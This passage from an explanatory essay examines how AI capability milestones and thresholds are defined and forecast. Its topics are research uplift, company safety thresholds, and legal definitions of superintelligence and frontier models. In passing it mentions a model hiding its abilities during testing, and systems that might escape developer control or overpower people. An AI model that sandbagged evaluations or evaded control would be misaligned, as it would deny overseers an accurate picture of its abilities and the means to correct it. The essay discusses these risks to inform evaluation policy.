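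The comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI's researchers would have kept an older model, which also saves them time. Still, the choice of uplift figure has a large effect on the forecast. With the same doubling time, a present uplift of 4, the average in an Anthropic survey from April, would put the Automated Coder about 13 months away, while an uplift of 1.3 would put it 30 months away.

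A company could check its staff's estimates of how much AI helps them by having some teams work without it for a few weeks. It might not want to publish the result, since a high figure could attract regulators as well as investors. Milestones based on research ability would also miss a system that was mediocre at research but excellent at hacking or persuasion.

### Thresholds in company policies

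Companies' safety policies often set thresholds for particular abilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and require stronger protections once a model reaches them. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress concerns the effect of AI on research, and applies if the company observes or expects a sufficient speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

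Including expectations is reasonable because precautions may take months to prepare, and a threshold based only on observation could be crossed before anyone is ready. But it also makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. Two honest companies with the same models could reach different conclusions, and a company that wanted to avoid the precautions could lower its expectations. Aguilera Briones's questions apply here too, because Anthropic both wrote the threshold and decided when it had been met.

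Thresholds for particular abilities are easier to test. A company can give a model a set of locked computers and count how many it enters. A low count is weaker evidence than a high one, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or the model may have been hiding what it can do. A list of thresholds also leaves out any ability its authors did not think of.

### Superintelligence in law

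Campaigners and lawmakers still use the general word. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organized in 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement expresses a public demand clearly, but the ban would be hard to enforce because a developer can't be sure before training what a model will be able to do. As Dung pointed out, a machine might also overpower people without being superintelligent.

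The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines an artificial superintelligence as a system that can operate autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The last condition makes danger part of the definition. If a law applied only to such systems, officials would have to show that a system might escape control before they could use the law to prevent the escape.

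California's SB 53, from 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company can calculate this number before training begins, when there is no trained model to test. But a company can also stay just below the limit, and the limit becomes less informative as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model trained three years from now with an eighth of 10²⁶ operations would be as capable as one trained at the limit today, but the definition would not cover it.

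The same law describes catastrophic risk by outcomes, including an incident in which a model evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This description is close to what people fear, but officials can't use it to decide in advance which models to examine, so the law also needs the crude measure of computing power.

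### What a list leaves out

A general concept of intelligence can help predict abilities that nobody has listed. Suppose evaluators have tests for hacking, biology and AI research, but none for coordinating thousands of copies of a model. They might still get some warning from a general score. If coordination scores correlated at 0.8 with general scores, a model with a general score two standard deviations above average would be expected to score about 1.6 standard deviations above average on coordination, with about a 95% chance of scoring between 0.4 and 2.8 above.

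Scores on existing benchmarks can help predict how a model will do on a test that nobody has run, but only if the new ability correlates with those already measured, as most benchmark scores for language models have so far. The correlation could be much weaker for abilities that are hard to train or unlike anything in existing benchmarks, which are also the abilities evaluators are most likely to have left out.

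A general score is therefore better for deciding when to search for new abilities than for deciding whether a model is safe. A company could agree to pay outside experts to spend a month searching for abilities its tests did not cover whenever a model's score on a broad index rose by a set amount. If the experts found a dangerous ability, the company could add a test and a threshold for it. A model with a low general score would still have to take the existing tests, in case it was dangerous in a narrow area.
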